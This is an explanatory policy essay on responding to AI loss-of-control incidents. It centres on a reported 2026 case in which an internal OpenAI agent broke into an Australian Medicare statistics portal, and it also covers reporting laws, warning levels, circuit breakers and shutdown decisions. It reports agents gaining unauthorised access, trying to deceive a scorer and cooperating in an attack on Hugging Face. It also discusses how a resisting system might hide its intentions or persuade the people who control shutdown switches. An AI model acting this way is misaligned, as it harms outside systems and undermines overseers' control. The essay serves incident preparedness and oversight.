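In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia.

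The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The breach was a deviation, the mildest of Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, but it shows how long each step of a response can take.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | |
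| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | Up to 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 5 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for most of that time. It found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

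OpenAI then waited another four weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation first so it could give a detailed account, and now says it should have shared its early findings sooner. A short warning would have let Services Australia close the portal while the investigation continued.

The government lost time too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which often received hoaxes. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

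These delays add up, so saving a day at any step shortens the response equally. The government's delay was probably the least expensive to shorten. A verified contact at each AI company and each major agency would cost very little and could have removed most of the five-day delay. But even an instant response from Services Australia would not have shortened the 84 days before it. That required better monitoring at OpenAI and an earlier warning.

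### Duties to report incidents

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 15-day limit would have brought OpenAI's warning forward by two weeks. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground, even if it had happened in California.

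A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition that includes any system operating beyond its intended scope. If a reporting law used that definition, it would cover the Medicare breach, but also thousands of trivial errors. Officials could miss a serious report among the trivial ones, much as OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox full of hoaxes. One solution would be to require quick reports only when an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt.

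Australia is planning something closer to this. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

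A reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident is weak because it doesn't require the company to look for incidents. OpenAI would have had nothing to report if it had never searched its old runs. If reports lead to penalties, a company may even prefer not to look. Australia's proposals partly address this. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and allow independent evaluation of their models.

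Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government's review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. If courts treated monitoring as a reasonable step, a company could not escape responsibility by not knowing what its model was doing.

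### Finding the source and deciding who can act

Services Australia knew who was responsible because OpenAI told it. Without such a message, officials might not know whether they were dealing with a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system acting without instructions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president during a global cyberattack. The attackers were rogue AI agents, but participants had to work this out. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Responding to the wrong source could make the crisis worse, for example by starting a conflict with a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

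Even when officials know the source of a loss of control, they may not know who can order a shutdown, or when. RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

| Stage | Problem | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Experts disagree about which capabilities and warning signs matter, and outsiders verify few of the developers' tests | A shared definition and criteria, better benchmarks, and more sharing of information, including about who is using computing power |
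| Escalation | Developers have no consistent way to decide when a risk becomes an emergency | Escalation plans that developers rehearse, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and coordination between countries |
| Containment | Firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough | Fast and flexible containment measures, more research, tested arguments that a system is safe, and better protection of model weights |

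Of these measures, mandatory reporting and rehearsed escalation look most useful in light of the Medicare breach. A rehearsal would probably have shown that the company had no better contact than a public inbox. A shared definition of loss of control would have helped less, because it is clear without one that an agent should not break into a government website.

Participants in European exercises also wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Chatham House, a London policy institute, similarly argues for preparing diplomatic tools in advance, because improvising them from scratch during an AI crisis would probably take too long. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response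 Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Companies also need to be clear about who has the authority to stop and restart a test. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack but let the tests continue. A rule could have required tests to stop automatically after unauthorised internet access and allowed only a senior person to restart them.

### Which warning level did 2026 reach?

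The Institute for Security and Technology proposes using warning levels to help officials decide when to act. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. Analysts look for seven indicators:

- scheming;
- manipulation;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- pursuit of unintended goals that worked in training but cause harm elsewhere;
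- gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

The level depends on where these indicators appear, how often, and how much harm they do.

| Level | Evidence | Reached in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production | Yes, and exceeded |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Yes, and exceeded |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator | Yes |
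| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern | Yes, if tests that affect outside systems count |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm | Partly |
| 5 | Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective correction and harm at scale | No |

The attack on Hugging Face showed at least three of the indicators. Agents gained unauthorised access, tried to find a way to deceive a scorer, and cooperated, as they had learned to in training, where this did harm. The attack, the Medicare breach and the breaches disclosed by other developers form a consistent pattern.

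Level 3 is the more sensible rating for these incidents, because the Medicare portal was in real use and a warning system should count harm to outsiders. A literal reading of the scale would put them no higher than Level 2, because "production" normally refers to systems in real use. OpenAI calls the Medicare work an internal evaluation, and the other breaches also happened during tests.

The Hugging Face attack meets some of the conditions for Level 4, but incidents were not yet widespread among products in ordinary use, and the wording doesn't make clear whether a case has to meet every condition. Level 5 clearly doesn't apply, because Hugging Face could shut the agents out and OpenAI could end their runs.

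### Stopping the system

Ross Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses to accidents and to systems that deliberately resist. In an accident, such as trading agents driving one another's prices down, disconnecting the systems from one another may be enough. Automatic circuit breakers suit this because they act faster than people and are easy to reset. Gruetzemacher wants them to fail safe, so that damage to the breaker disconnects the AI system.

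If a system is resisting, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a higher authority. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next restrict networks or computing power more widely, and the most severe shut down power or industrial production. People would keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone.

Containing a system doesn't by itself remove the threat. If operators disconnect a faulty agent, then reconnect it without finding the fault, they face the same threat as before. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

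False alarms can trigger circuit breakers. Mistakenly halting a share market for 15 minutes does little harm, but mistakenly cutting off a country's electricity could kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe measures. Those measures require human judgement, which takes time, and the delay gives a capable system more opportunity to spread.

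### Can people recover if the system resists?

MIRI expects every barrier that comes after capability growth, including recovery, to fail against a superintelligent system. How strong this objection is depends on how much control has been lost.

Whether people can reverse a loss of control depends on how severe it is. They can easily contain deviations. In a strict loss of control, the harm is permanent by definition. Bounded loss is the disputed case. Recovery is possible by definition, but nobody can be sure during an incident that the loss will stay bounded, because a system that resists well enough could turn it into a strict one.

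Whether people can regain control of a system may depend on how far it has spread before anyone notices. Many participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents were responsible for the attacks, because the agents had already spread through so many computer systems. They wanted better tools for analysing attacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis.

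Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses would be impossible to reverse, but argues that preparation can make them merely "extremely costly". He proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from hardware under human control. Power stations could have shutdown switches that can't be reached through any computer network, and restarting them could require two people on site.

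This is a good answer to the claim that defenders would have to outthink a superintelligence. Greater intelligence doesn't help a system hack a switch that has no network connection. But a system might persuade the people who control the switch, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this is harder to guard against. Engineers would also have to find every way a loss of control could become irreversible and install protections in many countries before they were needed. He calls this work highly tractable, but says it would take significant resources and that it's unclear who could manage it.

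He also suggests that strong preparations would deter a system from attempting a takeover. That might work on a system that weighs its chances, but such a system could respond by hiding its intentions for longer. The physical protections are valuable even if they deter nothing. They also limit a system's power, which is an earlier intervention point, so much of the work that makes recovery possible has to happen there.

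### Why dependence makes shutdown harder

Services Australia closed the Medicare portal on the day it confirmed the flaw. Few people needed the statistics urgently, so the decision was fairly easy. It would have been much harder if the agent had broken into a system that pays doctors.

A simple rule shows how dependence raises the evidence that decision-makers need. If they care only about expected losses, and a shutdown would prevent all the harm, they should shut a system down when:

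probability that the threat is real × harm prevented > cost of shutdown

Suppose a real incident would do $20 billion of harm. If shutting the system down costs $2 billion, decision-makers should do it once they are more than 10% sure the incident is real. If the economy comes to depend on the system and a shutdown costs $10 billion, they should wait until they are more than 50% sure. Getting that extra certainty might take days, and a system that is out of control could spread in the meantime.

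Preparation can bring the threshold back down. If backup services cut the cost of shutdown to $1 billion, decision-makers can act at 5%. This is why Gruetzemacher treats spare power supplies and stores of food and medicine as protections against AI. They have no direct effect on an AI system, but leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people will survive it.

Backups are useful in lesser emergencies too. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as companies build agents into complex systems. But a backup has to be independent of the system it replaces. A hospital that switches from one AI scheduling service to another gains little if both run on the same faulty model.

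Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, so they are little help against gradual dependence. An organisation can lose its ability to work without AI over ten years without crossing any threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment. People can reverse it if they keep the right to make decisions and have both something to replace the AI with and institutions able to make the change.

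Organisations can test whether they can manage without their AI systems by practising. A hospital that runs without them for one day twice a year will learn what a shutdown would disrupt and which skills its staff are losing, while some staff can still teach those skills to the others.
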